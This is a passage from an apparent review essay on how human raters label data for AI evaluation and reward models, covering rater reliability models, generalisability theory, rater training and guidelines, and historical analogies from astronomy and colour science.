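The assumption of one true category causes a different problem when people disagree for good reasons. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to the DICES safety labels. In the part of the dataset where over 100 people had judged nearly every conversation, the method gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of conversations. It also estimated that people recognised a truly safe conversation only 50–61% of the time. It counted raters as wrong when they thought a conversation was safe and most others didn't.

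Kohli also tested how well small samples reproduced the split of opinion in the full group. With ten labels per conversation, the Dawid-Skene probabilities were, by one standard measure, about 13 times as far from the full split as the raw proportions. Kohli acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to Dawid-Skene if safety has a single right answer, because the method was designed to find that answer and not to preserve the split. Which result is better depends on whether the labels are meant to measure the right answer or the split of opinion.

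### Consistency parameters in the Bradley-Terry model

Developers can adapt the Bradley-Terry model to raters who differ in care or skill. Liu and colleagues describe a common version, which multiplies the gap between two scores by a number for each rater:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_j(r_A − r_B)))

If the gap is 1, a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, as in the ordinary model. A rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) also allows negative values, so a rater with β = −1 picks A only 27% of the time. Training can then reverse this rater's labels, which helps if the rater misread the scale or is trying to sabotage the project.

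All raters still share the same scores, r_A and r_B, so a low β means that a rater's choices don't follow those scores closely. The rater may be careless or may consistently want something different.

Negative values of β make this ambiguity more serious. Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so developers can't tell from the labels alone which raters are reversed. They usually assume that most raters are reliable. Suppose seven raters like detailed answers and three like brief ones, and the pairs differ mainly in length. The three will get negative values, and training will treat each of their votes for a brief answer as evidence for the detailed one.

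Liu and colleagues also point out that a single number can't describe a rater who is reliable about cookery but unreliable about law. Some newer methods let β vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background. Others give individuals or groups their own scores, which comes closer to the idea that each rater has their own true value. Liu and colleagues think the central problem is choosing between an average, a group's preference and an individual's, and they put this ahead of fitting a richer model.

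One can also estimate the reliability of each label instead of each rater. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the label reflects the true preference and 0 means that it reflects the opposite. Because there are as many weights as labels, the data can't determine them without the further assumption that most comparisons are reliable. Training then gives less weight to labels that don't fit the general pattern. Some of these will be misclicks, but others may be correct minority labels.

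### How reliability depends on the number of raters

Even with these corrections, a project still needs enough raters. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, can be used to estimate how many. It splits the variance in scores by source, then calculates how much variance from each source would remain with a different number of raters or items.

Suppose a panel scores several AI systems on the same prompts, and every rater scores every answer. The reliability of the systems' average scores is:

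G = V_s / (V_s + V_sr/n_r + V_si/n_i + V_e/(n_r × n_i))

V_s is the variance between systems, which the project is meant to detect. V_sr is the variance from raters who favour particular systems, for example because one system writes longer responses. V_si is the variance from systems that do better on some items than on others, and V_e is the remaining variance. n_r is the number of raters and n_i is the number of items. A G of 1 would mean that a new panel with new items would reproduce the differences between systems exactly.

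General severity doesn't appear in the formula, because a harsh rater who scores every system lowers all their scores equally. Severity would matter if the developers wanted to know whether a system's average exceeded a fixed mark, such as 4 out of 5.

Suppose V_s is 1 and V_sr is 2. With three raters, the second term is 2/3, so G can't exceed 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.60, however many items the developers add, because a rater who likes one system's style will like it on every item. With nine raters, the limit is 1/(1 + 2/9), or 0.82. The table also uses illustrative values of 4 for V_si and 12 for V_e.

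| Raters | 100 items | 1,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Reliability is 0.78 when nine raters score 100 items each (900 scores per system), but only 0.60 when three raters score 1,000 items each (3,000 scores per system).

The same limit applies to labels for training. Suppose people's liking for long answers has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The average among 20 randomly chosen raters will typically differ from the population average by about 0.11 (0.5/√20), and having the same 20 people label more pairs won't reduce the difference. This matters for projects that rely on a few raters, as Bai and colleagues' did at one stage.

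### Three raters, eight systems and a few emojis

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) used generalisability theory to re-examine their own benchmark. Eight language models had each summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. For 290 Bangla sentences, three fluent speakers each scored all eight models' summaries from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 scores.

The choice of system accounted for 0.7% of the variation in scores. Differences between the raters' average scores accounted for 22.1%, and differences between sentences for 18.8%. One rater averaged 2.86 and another 4.35.

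The researchers first used a conventional analysis, which averages over the three raters and treats the sentences as the sample. They found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, but this result only describes what these three people prefer. When the researchers treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant.

Removing one rater could also change the winner. With all three raters, the model Gemma-3-27B came first. It stayed first when the researchers left out the second rater, but Claude-3-Haiku won without the first rater and Mistral-Large won without the third. Claude-3-Haiku's position ranged from first to last. (The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that the winner changes whichever rater is removed.)

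Much of the disagreement seems to come from the three raters' different tastes for emojis. Systems that used more emojis tended to score higher, but an extra emoji was associated with 0.33 more points from one rater, 0.09 more from another and no clear change from the third. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared systems only on sentences where both used the same number of emojis, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

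Sadab and Sakhawat calculate a reliability of 0.336 and estimate that the benchmark would need 27 raters to reach 0.8. Even 27 may be too few, because the systems' average scores varied less than would be expected from the raters' disagreements about the systems alone (F = 0.59, compared with an expected value of about 1 if the systems were equally good). The usual estimate of the variance between systems would therefore be zero, and so would the reliability. The figure of 0.336 seems to include some of the raters' disagreement as if it were a difference between systems. Any such estimate is rough with only three raters, who had similar backgrounds.

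Small panels can be adequate when the differences are large. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared AI and human consultations. They agreed only moderately about individual scores, but all four preferred the AI's consultations on every criterion. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI's scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons, and leaving out any one rater didn't change the result. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that two human raters and two writing tasks per student were enough for a coefficient of 0.81 in essay marking. Students' writing probably varies far more than the emojis of eight capable language models did.

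### More raters per item or more items?

A project with a fixed budget can buy several labels for each item or single labels for more items, and studies disagree about which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of machine translation systems were consistently more stable when one rater scored each document than when two raters scored each document in a set half the size. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets and found that, for a fixed number of labels, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison between two systems more reproducible.

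Distinguishing the number of raters per item from the number in the whole project makes the two results easier to reconcile. In the earlier example, nine raters who all score the same 100 items give a reliability of 0.78. If each rater instead scores a different set of 100 items, the reliability rises slightly, to 0.81, for the same number of labels. Each rater should still score every system's output for a given item, as the translation study recommends, so that the rater's severity cancels out when the systems are compared. Developers also need some items scored by more than one rater if they want to measure agreement.

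Many labels per item are worth collecting when the goal is to learn how opinion splits on each item. Kohli trained models on a dataset in which 100 people had judged, for each pair of sentences, whether one followed from the other. With about ten labels per pair, a model could predict the proportions of each answer nearly as well as with all 100, but it needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs divided people.

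Both approaches can give false confidence if the analysis ignores who supplied each label. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a system whose responses matched those of human raters and another with 30% of its responses randomly altered. In a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant with 500 labels if the analysis treated each item's raters as unrelated to the next item's, but it took 2,500 labels when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. Twenty labels from one person contain less information than 20 from different people, because the person's habits affect all of them.

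### Precision and resolution

When scientists report a measurement, they usually also report their instrument's resolution, which is the smallest difference it can detect. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) argue that researchers should do the same for datasets built from human ratings. They also recommend reporting other properties, including precision, which is how much repeated readings of the same thing vary.

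Their example is WS353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs that 13 to 16 people rated for similarity from 0 to 10. The standard deviation of the ratings for a pair averaged 1.7, which describes the precision of a single rater. The average of 13 ratings is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.47 (1.7/√13).

To measure resolution, Welty and colleagues showed people two word pairs and asked which was more similar. Thirteen raters judged each of 200 comparisons, and could also rate the pairs as equally similar. Their choices matched the original scores at least 95% of the time only when those scores were 1.8 or more points apart. By that standard, WS353 can't reliably order the two word pairs in about 46% of all possible comparisons.

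Welty and colleagues then re-examined four systems that researchers had ranked with WS353. They correlated each system's scores with each rater's, found no significant differences between the systems, and concluded that the benchmark couldn't distinguish them. That conclusion is probably too strong. Their test treated each system's raters as a separate group, although the same people were used for all four, so it counted differences between raters as noise when they should have cancelled out. The systems also kept the same order when Welty and colleagues collected new ratings for the same word pairs, which would be surprising if the differences between systems were accidental.

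Resolution is still worth publishing beside a ranking. Based on the emoji study's numbers, two systems' average scores would have had to differ by about 0.46 points for the difference to be significant with three raters, but the best and worst of the eight systems were only 0.34 points apart.

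## What does training raters to a common standard achieve?

Statistical models correct for raters' habits after the labels are collected. Most projects also try to change those habits beforehand, by giving raters written guidelines and tests and by checking their work. This usually raises agreement between raters. Whether it also makes the labels more valid depends on what the developers want to measure.

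### From guidelines to drift checks

The InstructGPT researchers tested candidates by having them flag sensitive text, rank model outputs, write replies to sensitive prompts, and name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the replies from 1 to 7. They looked for about 75% agreement and a reply score of 6, but treated both as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. The people they hired went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. The researchers also rewrote instructions that proved confusing. This probably improved later labels, but it also means that labels from different months may measure slightly different things.

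Lv and colleagues gave an entry test to the 16 experts who compared research reports. Each expert judged 20 practice pairs whose reference labels the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. To start work, an expert had to match at least 80% of those labels and pass a follow-up conversation with the lead rater. Someone guessing at random would match that many less than 1% of the time, so the test screens out guessers. It separates good raters from average ones less reliably. A rater who would match 75% of such labels in the long run has a 41% chance of reaching 80% on the test, and one who would match 85% has a 17% chance of falling short. The researchers wanted raters to understand the criteria the same way, without imposing one taste. But each practice pair had a single correct choice, so an expert who understood the criteria but weighed them differently could still fail.

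Raters often discuss practice items as well. Under the guidelines for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of models' advice, two raters independently score the same ten responses from 0 to 3. They then discuss every gap of two or more points and agree on how to handle recurring ambiguities.

Agreement on the items raters discussed in a calibration session is weak evidence that the session worked. Yang and Liu (2026), in *ProcessPrefBench*, tested whether models apply preferences that a user revealed in an earlier conversation. To check their AI judge, they had two people score 30 answers. They report a kappa of 0.72 after calibration, but acknowledge that they measured it on the calibration items themselves. Testing the two raters on new answers would show whether they had learned a shared rule or had only settled those 30 cases. In *FactPICO*, evaluators of medical summaries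 did agree more after discussion on documents they had not discussed. Discussion also can't replace specialist knowledge. Yang and Liu's remaining disagreements centred on answers that required it, which the non-expert rater scored systematically higher.

Many projects mix items with known labels into the real work. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of people labelling text with help from language models, mixed two check questions into each person's 20 items, using questions on which almost all of an earlier group had agreed, such as 13 or 14 people out of 15. Questions this easy show whether a rater has understood the task, but not how the rater handles close cases.

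Raters' standards can also drift over time. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes a routine for preventing and detecting this, with a two-hour training session, 100 practice items with feedback, regular calibration sessions during the project, and a second labelling of 10% of the items after a week. If a whole team becomes stricter together, its members will still agree with one another, so only repeated items or fixed reference labels will reveal the change.

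Some projects also appoint people to review the labels. For *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of models' writing, two of 36 writing experts scored each text. The researchers then had the five experts who had agreed most with the others recheck all the labels intended for publication. Choosing reviewers this way makes sense if the aim is a shared standard, but if the experts simply had different tastes, it gave more weight to the most common one.

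### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to apply one stated view, as when a social media company has moderators enforce its content policy. Descriptive instructions ask raters for their own view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions did not present personalised answers as better. Descriptive projects still need some quality control, and in this one the researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements for reasons that included failed attention checks.

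Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind better in itself. They object to instructions that leave the choice open, because the resulting labels are neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one policy. The choice also determines how raters should be checked. Testing them against the designers' labels makes sense only if they are there, in Coyne's terms, to extend the designers' judgement.

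To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
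| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked about "criteria" but given only a short definition, and its members agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal view. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The researchers infer that raters with little guidance tend to fall back on their own opinions.

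The guidelines seem to have raised agreement mainly by leading people to give the less common label to the same posts, rather than trivially, by steering everyone toward one label for nearly every post. The agreement rates and kappas imply that the less common label made up about a fifth of all labels in the descriptive group and still about a sixth in the prescriptive group.

The experiment used one set of guidelines and one set of posts, and it wasn't designed to test whether the guidelines defined hate speech well. Some later work has adopted the distinction without retesting it. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends prescriptive instructions for management research, especially when language models do the labelling, because a model cannot ask what an unclear rule means.

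### Do raters follow the guidelines?

Two raters can give the same label for different reasons, so agreement doesn't prove that they applied the guidelines. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, tested this with four people and 200 sentences from news articles. One pair used 12 guidelines to label each sentence as subjective or objective. The other pair never saw the labels. They recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers converted their answers into labels.

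The second pair's alpha for labels rose from 0.46 in the first batch of 100 sentences to 0.58 in the second. Their alphas for which guidelines applied were lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. In most cases where they chose different guidelines, they still gave the same label. These figures are rough because each pair had only two people.

The pair who labelled directly reported relying less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the study went on. They consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues point out that this may be harmless, since raters can absorb rules and apply them from memory, but no one can tell from the labels alone whether they did. Recording the guidelines makes the reasoning visible, but it took about 90 seconds per sentence, compared with 36 for direct labelling.

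### How well trained teams perform

Some of the most detailed recent figures come from *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study that collected human scores to test whether AI judges favour their own outputs. Three members of a trained in-house team scored each of 5,364 answers on six criteria. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged answers, some with the words of each sentence in reverse order and others with up to a third of their characters missing. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to mark these down and had others redo their work. A more expert team separately scored 210 answers as a reference.

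| Criterion | Scores matching the experts | Correlation with the experts | All three raters agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 84% | 0.56 | 68% | 0.47 |
| Completeness | 87% | 0.47 | 67% | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 92% | 0.37 | 90% | 0.31 |
| Faithfulness | 92% | 0.21 | 83% | 0.15 |
| Logical robustness | 95% | 0.23 | 87% | 0.14 |
| Conciseness | 95% | 0.12 | 88% | 0.15 |
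| Average | 91% | 0.33 | 81% | 0.28 |

The 91% average came from a lenient test. Three experts scored each reference answer, and a rater's score counted as a match if it fell anywhere from the experts' lowest score to their highest. A rater who gave every answer full marks would have matched on each answer that at least one expert had given full marks.

The raters matched the experts most often on conciseness and logical robustness, where the correlations were among the lowest. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low alphas to skewed scores, and skew would explain this pattern too. If three raters each gave the same score to 93% of answers, chosen at random, all three would agree about 80% of the time without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The trained team's scores rarely fell outside the experts' range, but on most criteria there is little evidence that the team could rank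 answers of similar quality. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show what the training added.

*REWARD-ROBUST RLHF IN LLMS* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained and untrained raters on 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. One group consisted of highly educated internal raters who had been through several rounds of training, and the other of people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group called a tie and the other did not. Training may therefore have affected when raters saw a difference more than which answer they preferred. But the groups also differed in education and employment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, and the study had no independent standard for which group's verdicts were right.

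GPT-4 also labelled 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the trained raters and the public had disagreed on them. It matched the trained raters on 64% and the public on 44%. Because these pairs were harder by design, the 64% is not directly comparable with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, though the paper contrasts the two figures as if people were more consistent than AI.

In the InstructGPT project, reward models trained on labels from some of the screened raters predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The models had therefore learned more than the quirks of individual raters. However, all the raters had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people outside the pool.

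AI tools may help with some judgements more than others. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data and reward models, researchers relabelled pairs that already had human-verified labels. People without AI tools matched 81% of the uncontroversial labels and 76% of the potentially controversial ones. A procedure that combined language models with human curation matched 87% and 77%, while models alone matched 75% and 63%. The gain over unaided people was almost entirely on the uncontroversial labels, where checking facts helps most. If the original labellers had used similar tools, some of the gain would reflect a shared method. Projects meant to collect raters' own preferences have a further reason for caution, because a rater who consults a model may record the model's choice instead of their own.

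### Grading against a rubric

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of smaller ones. In HealthBench, at least two physicians judged whether each answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Together, these disagreement rates imply a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of just under 0.4. Stricter screening of physicians would have helped very little, since leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

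*MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, reports a different measure for the same judgements, macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Physicians scored 0.672 against one another, and the model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against them.

Agreement was higher in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) than in HealthBench. Professionals wrote a separate rubric for each task in law and finance. Each criterion had to test one thing, and most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer met it. Two experts graded answers to 101 tasks and agreed with a kappa of 0.589. The narrow criteria probably helped, though the subjects and answers also differed from those in HealthBench.

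Raters who agree on how to apply a rubric may still disagree about what belongs in it. An independent expert accepted 93.9% of the PRBench criteria as valid, but accepting a plausible criterion is easier than thinking of the same one. When experts wrote their own rubrics for the same questions in the checks for *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%. Reviewers for *ProfBench* (2025), another benchmark of professional tasks, marked 41.4% of the experts' criteria as needing improvement at some stage. A rubric therefore moves much of the judgement from graders to the people who write the criteria, and agreement among graders doesn't show whether another author would have written different ones.

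### Essay markers, tasting panels and consumers

Large essay exams use much the same procedure as preference labelling. Markers typically study sample essays that senior examiners have scored, pass a qualifying test, and then mark live essays with some pre-scored ones hidden among them. When two markers differ by too much, a third usually decides. The aim is fairness, since a student's grade shouldn't depend on who read the essay. Markers' personal taste is unwanted in this setting, and few students would object to an exam board suppressing it.

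Even so, some criteria remain difficult to score consistently. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), two to four people scored students' responses to economics tasks against a rubric. Alpha was 0.65 for the total score but 0.30 for coherence and 0.17 for argumentation. A total can look fairly reliable even when raters disagree about its parts, which matters to developers who want to train a reward model on one part alone.

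Food and drink companies often separate describing a product from judging how much people like it, two jobs that preference labelling tends to combine. A trained panel of about ten people scores qualities such as sweetness or bitterness against reference samples, such as sugar solutions of known strength. A much larger group of untrained consumers says how much they like the product. Companies generally avoid asking the trained panel what it likes, because training changes how people taste and because so few specialists are a poor sample of customers.

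Similar agreement is possible when rating AI outputs. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, had two clinically trained raters score replies on separate factors. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, although the second figure could plausibly range from 0.39 to 0.85. Agreement was far better than among the three psychiatrists who shared a rubric, but the tasks and measures differed too much for a direct comparison.

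The InstructGPT raters did both jobs, applying the researchers' definitions but settling borderline cases by their own preferences. In a project that followed the food industry, trained raters would record whether an answer contained a false claim or a disclaimer, and a broad sample of users would choose the answer they preferred. Developers could then estimate how much each feature affects what people like. They would still have to decide what to do when users prefer the answer with the false claim. The analogy is also limited because helpfulness has no equivalent of a sugar solution.

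### What a common standard leaves out

Training raters to a common standard can raise agreement by changing the question they are asked. Raters told always to choose the shorter answer, for example, would agree more often, but their labels would only record which answer was shorter. If developers then present such labels as evidence of what people prefer, the higher agreement will make a mistaken claim look better supported.

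Training raters to a common standard can also remove minority judgements, especially when a project keeps only the items on which everyone agrees. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to set aside a user's stored preferences, had three people label each case and kept only the unanimous ones. This excluded cases such as a distinctive formatting style that some people find readable and others find inappropriate in formal writing. Excluding them was reasonable because the aim was a test with clear answers.

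The same filter would distort a dataset meant to represent preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Three randomly chosen raters will all agree only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), compared with about 86% when opinion is split 95 to 5, so the filter removes contested pairs far more often than easy ones. Among the 70–30 pairs that survive, 93% of the labels favour A, which shrinks the minority from 30% to 7%.

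Filtering also leaves gaps in what a model can learn. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a training dataset in Arabic and English. Teams excluded examples when the experts couldn't agree enough, typically because the questions had several plausible interpretations or needed nuance. The remaining examples give a model no direct training on the questions that most need careful handling.

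Defenders of written standards can reply that every project applies some standard, written or not. Results from Röttger and colleagues' control group support this. Given only a short definition, people seem to have used their own ideas of hate speech, so a majority label from such a group depends on whom the project recruited. Detailed guidelines at least put the chosen view in writing, and Röttger and colleagues argue that this lets other people review and challenge it. A minority can object more easily to a published rule than to one that exists only in the habits of a few dozen contractors.

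This is a good argument for writing standards down, but it depends on developers publishing them and raters following them. Röttger and colleagues add that no guidelines cover every case, that raters fill the gaps with personal judgement, and that choosing which view to encode can exclude minorities who have no part in writing the guidelines. They recommend using diverse raters even when instructions are prescriptive. Developers can also keep the labels each rater gave before any discussion or adjudication, so that others can see which disagreements the common standard removed.

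## Can a person be both the instrument and the object of measurement?

Training raters and correcting their scores both treat people as measuring instruments. Astronomers had to treat themselves this way two centuries ago, when they timed the stars by eye and ear. They eventually found ways to correct for errors in their own observations, but those methods depended on things that preference labelling often lacks.

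### The astronomers' personal equation

In the 1790s, observers at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich timed when a star crossed a wire in the telescope. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method. The observer counted the beats of a clock that ticked once a second, and noted the star's distance from the wire on the beats just before and just after it crossed. If the star was three units short of the wire on beat 10 and seven units past it on beat 11, it had crossed at 10.3 seconds.

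The Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, believed this method was accurate to about a tenth of a second. In 1796 he dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times were 0.8 seconds later than his own. The Greenwich clock depended on these timings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. At the equator, the Earth's surface moves about 370 metres in 0.8 seconds.

Mollon and Perkins went back to the raw records and found that Kinnebrook was the less consistent observer. The intervals between his timings at successive wires had a typical standard deviation of 0.46 seconds shortly before his dismissal, compared with 0.27 for Maskelyne in an earlier sample. But they point out that nobody has an external measure of either man's accuracy, so the 0.8-second difference between them may have arisen because Maskelyne was early, not because Kinnebrook was late.

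The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel had the same problem with better observers. Letters quoted in *Constant differences* (Hoffmann, 2007) show that in 1819 Bessel believed he had trained himself out of any such error. In 1821 he reported that a colleague, Henrik Walbeck, recorded stars about a second later than he did. By comparing several colleagues in a chain, Bessel could predict how far apart two of them would be, much as overlapping items link raters who never label the same answers. But the differences changed over time. In 1823 he wrote to another colleague that nobody could say which of them observed correctly, so astronomers could not rely on absolute times.

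A correspondent told Bessel that a constant timing error would do no harm if one observer made a whole series of observations, since it would shift every star equally. A rater's severity cancels out of a pairwise choice for the same reason. Comparing results between observatories was harder. According to Museums Victoria, the scientist Pietro Baracchi travelled to each Australian observatory in 1883 to compare his timings with those of its main observers. This put the observatories on a common standard, although Baracchi's own timings could still have been early or late.

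To find an observer's absolute error, astronomers needed a star whose true crossing time they knew. W. H. M. Christie, a later Astronomer Royal, had a machine built to supply artificial ones, which he describes in *Description of the Personal Equation Machine of the Royal Observatory, Greenwich* (Christie, 1887). Clockwork carried a plate with small illuminated holes past the telescope's wires. The observer timed these artificial stars in the usual way while electrical contacts recorded the true times. The difference was the observer's personal equation, and Christie could see how it varied with a star's speed, direction and brightness.

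Even this machine depended on human judgement, because someone had to line up the wires with the artificial star when setting the contacts. But the star stood still during this step, and a prism that reversed the image let Christie remove any remaining bias. He replaced a difficult judgement with an easier one whose errors he could control.

### The standard observer in colour measurement

A physicist can measure the wavelengths in two lights, but whether they look the same colour depends on who is looking. In a typical colour-matching experiment, a person adjusts a mixture of three coloured lights until it matches a test light. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) used results from such experiments to produce standard tables for converting any light's spectrum into three numbers. Two lights with the same three numbers match for the "standard observer".

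*CIE colorimetric system*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, describes the CIE standard observer as a "fictitious subject" that approximates the average of the young people with normal vision who took part in the experiments. CIE explains that using one set of tables lets people compare colour values obtained at different times and places.

A convention can make results comparable without making them right for everyone. The vision scientist Andrew Stockman argues that a mistaken choice made in 1924 about the eye's sensitivity to different wavelengths still causes problems in colour measurement. Stockman adds that the average observer hides sizeable individual differences, so the same values on the same display may look different to different people. Because the standard observer is supposed to represent human eyes, vision scientists can recognise these faults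 by testing more eyes.

A company could similarly define a "standard rater" by averaging a panel's labels. The results would be comparable from month to month, but the definition would be much less natural than the CIE's. People with normal colour vision make broadly similar matches because they have similar receptors, but nothing comparable makes people agree on how cautious or friendly an answer should be.

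### Pendrill's case for the person as instrument

Psychologists usually call the questionnaire the instrument and the people who answer it the sample. In *Metrology of human-based measurements*, Pendrill and Petersson (2015) propose treating the respondent as the instrument instead. The object of measurement is then the item, such as an exam question, a product or a chatbot's answer.

They treat the person as the instrument because this makes calibration possible. They cite earlier researchers who saw little practical use for measurement standards in social science, because a standard would have to include the particular people who took the test as well as the test itself. An IQ of 100, for instance, is the average score of a reference group. If the person is the instrument, a fixed item can serve as the standard, just as melting ice does for a thermometer.

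In one example, a person counts dots in a cloud. The experimenter already knows there are nine, so the useful result is how well the person can tell nine from ten. The simplest Rasch model separates the person from the item by setting the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the item's difficulty.

Error detection is the easiest case to calibrate in preference labelling. Developers can use errors of known difficulty to measure a rater's ability, then use that rater to measure the difficulty of other errors. Suppose they plant a false claim in an answer, and tests on a large, representative group put its difficulty at 1 logit. A rater who catches errors of this difficulty 88% of the time has log-odds of 2, and therefore an ability of 3. If the same rater catches a new kind of error only half the time, its difficulty is also 3.

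Pendrill and Petersson compare such items to the reference materials that chemists use, such as a blood sample with a certified cholesterol level. They imagine certified references for the difficulty of a physics concept and the quality of a health service. A physics question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the people tested, but the reference value for a health service would probably come from people's judgements, which would make it a convention, like the standard observer. Pendrill and Petersson describe the field as in its infancy and warn against assuming that the new references follow the same rules as physical units.

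They also stress that a human instrument decides as well as senses. Two raters may both notice that an answer is slightly evasive, but only one may think it evasive enough to reject. Calibration therefore has to cover both what raters notice and how they decide.

### Uher's case against

The psychologist Jana Uher rejects the idea that ordinary ratings are measurements. In *Statistics is not measurement* (2025), Uher requires a measurement result to have documented links to both the quantity being measured and a known reference quantity. When a shopper weighs apples, the apples press on the scale, which provides the first link. A chain of calibrations connects the scale's markings to the kilogram, which provides the second.

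The price of the apples is also a useful number, but it depends on supply, demand and the currency, and nobody finds it by putting the apples on an instrument. Uher thinks ratings are more like prices. They are "pragmatic quantifications", which can help people make decisions and predictions without measuring a property of the thing rated. Uher does not consider them inferior for this reason.

The main evidence comes from what raters say they were thinking. Uher (2018), in *Quantitative Data From Rating Scales*, reports a study in which 112 people interpreted the personality questionnaire item "tends to be lazy". Some thought of sleeping a lot, and others of eating fast food, missing deadlines or passing work on to colleagues. People gave about two interpretations each on average, so nobody had the item's full range of meanings in mind.

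In another study, 78 people rated how outgoing a film character was on a five-point scale and explained their choice. Only 10.7% of the explanations described weighing several pieces of evidence. About two-thirds gave reasons such as too little evidence or behaviour that did not seem genuine, though everyone had chosen a rating. Different raters also gave the same reason for different scores. Uher concludes that the measurement chain breaks twice, first when raters interpret the words privately and then when researchers turn the ticks into numbers and treat them as amounts.

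This is a serious problem for Pendrill's approach. The Rasch model's single severity figure can correct for a rater who is harsh about laziness, but not for raters who are judging different things. Uher adds that no analysis can put a property into the data if the raters did not encode it.

Preference labels avoid part of this criticism. The personality raters were judging from memory, but a rater who compares two answers usually has both on the screen. Uher sets comparative judgements aside, and accepts that people can rank things by qualities such as height when they perceive them close together. A pairwise choice also needs no rating scale, whose numbers might mean different things to different people. But "more helpful", unlike "taller", is still open to private interpretation.

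Uher's positive example is a trained observer who marks defined behaviours on a video. Anyone can return to the same moment and check the mark. Developers could get closer to this by having raters highlight the sentence they consider false or evasive. The highlight would show what the rater was responding to, but not how much that sentence affected the overall choice.

### Is there a quantity to measure?

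Pendrill and Petersson answer doubts about measuring minds with an argument from the psychologist J. P. Guilford. People can't see an object's weight, so they infer it from the movement of a pointer. They also have to infer appreciation of beauty from outward signs. Guilford thought the only logical difference was that the pointer's relation to weight is simpler, more dependable and more obvious. He didn't think this difference made appreciation of beauty impossible to measure.

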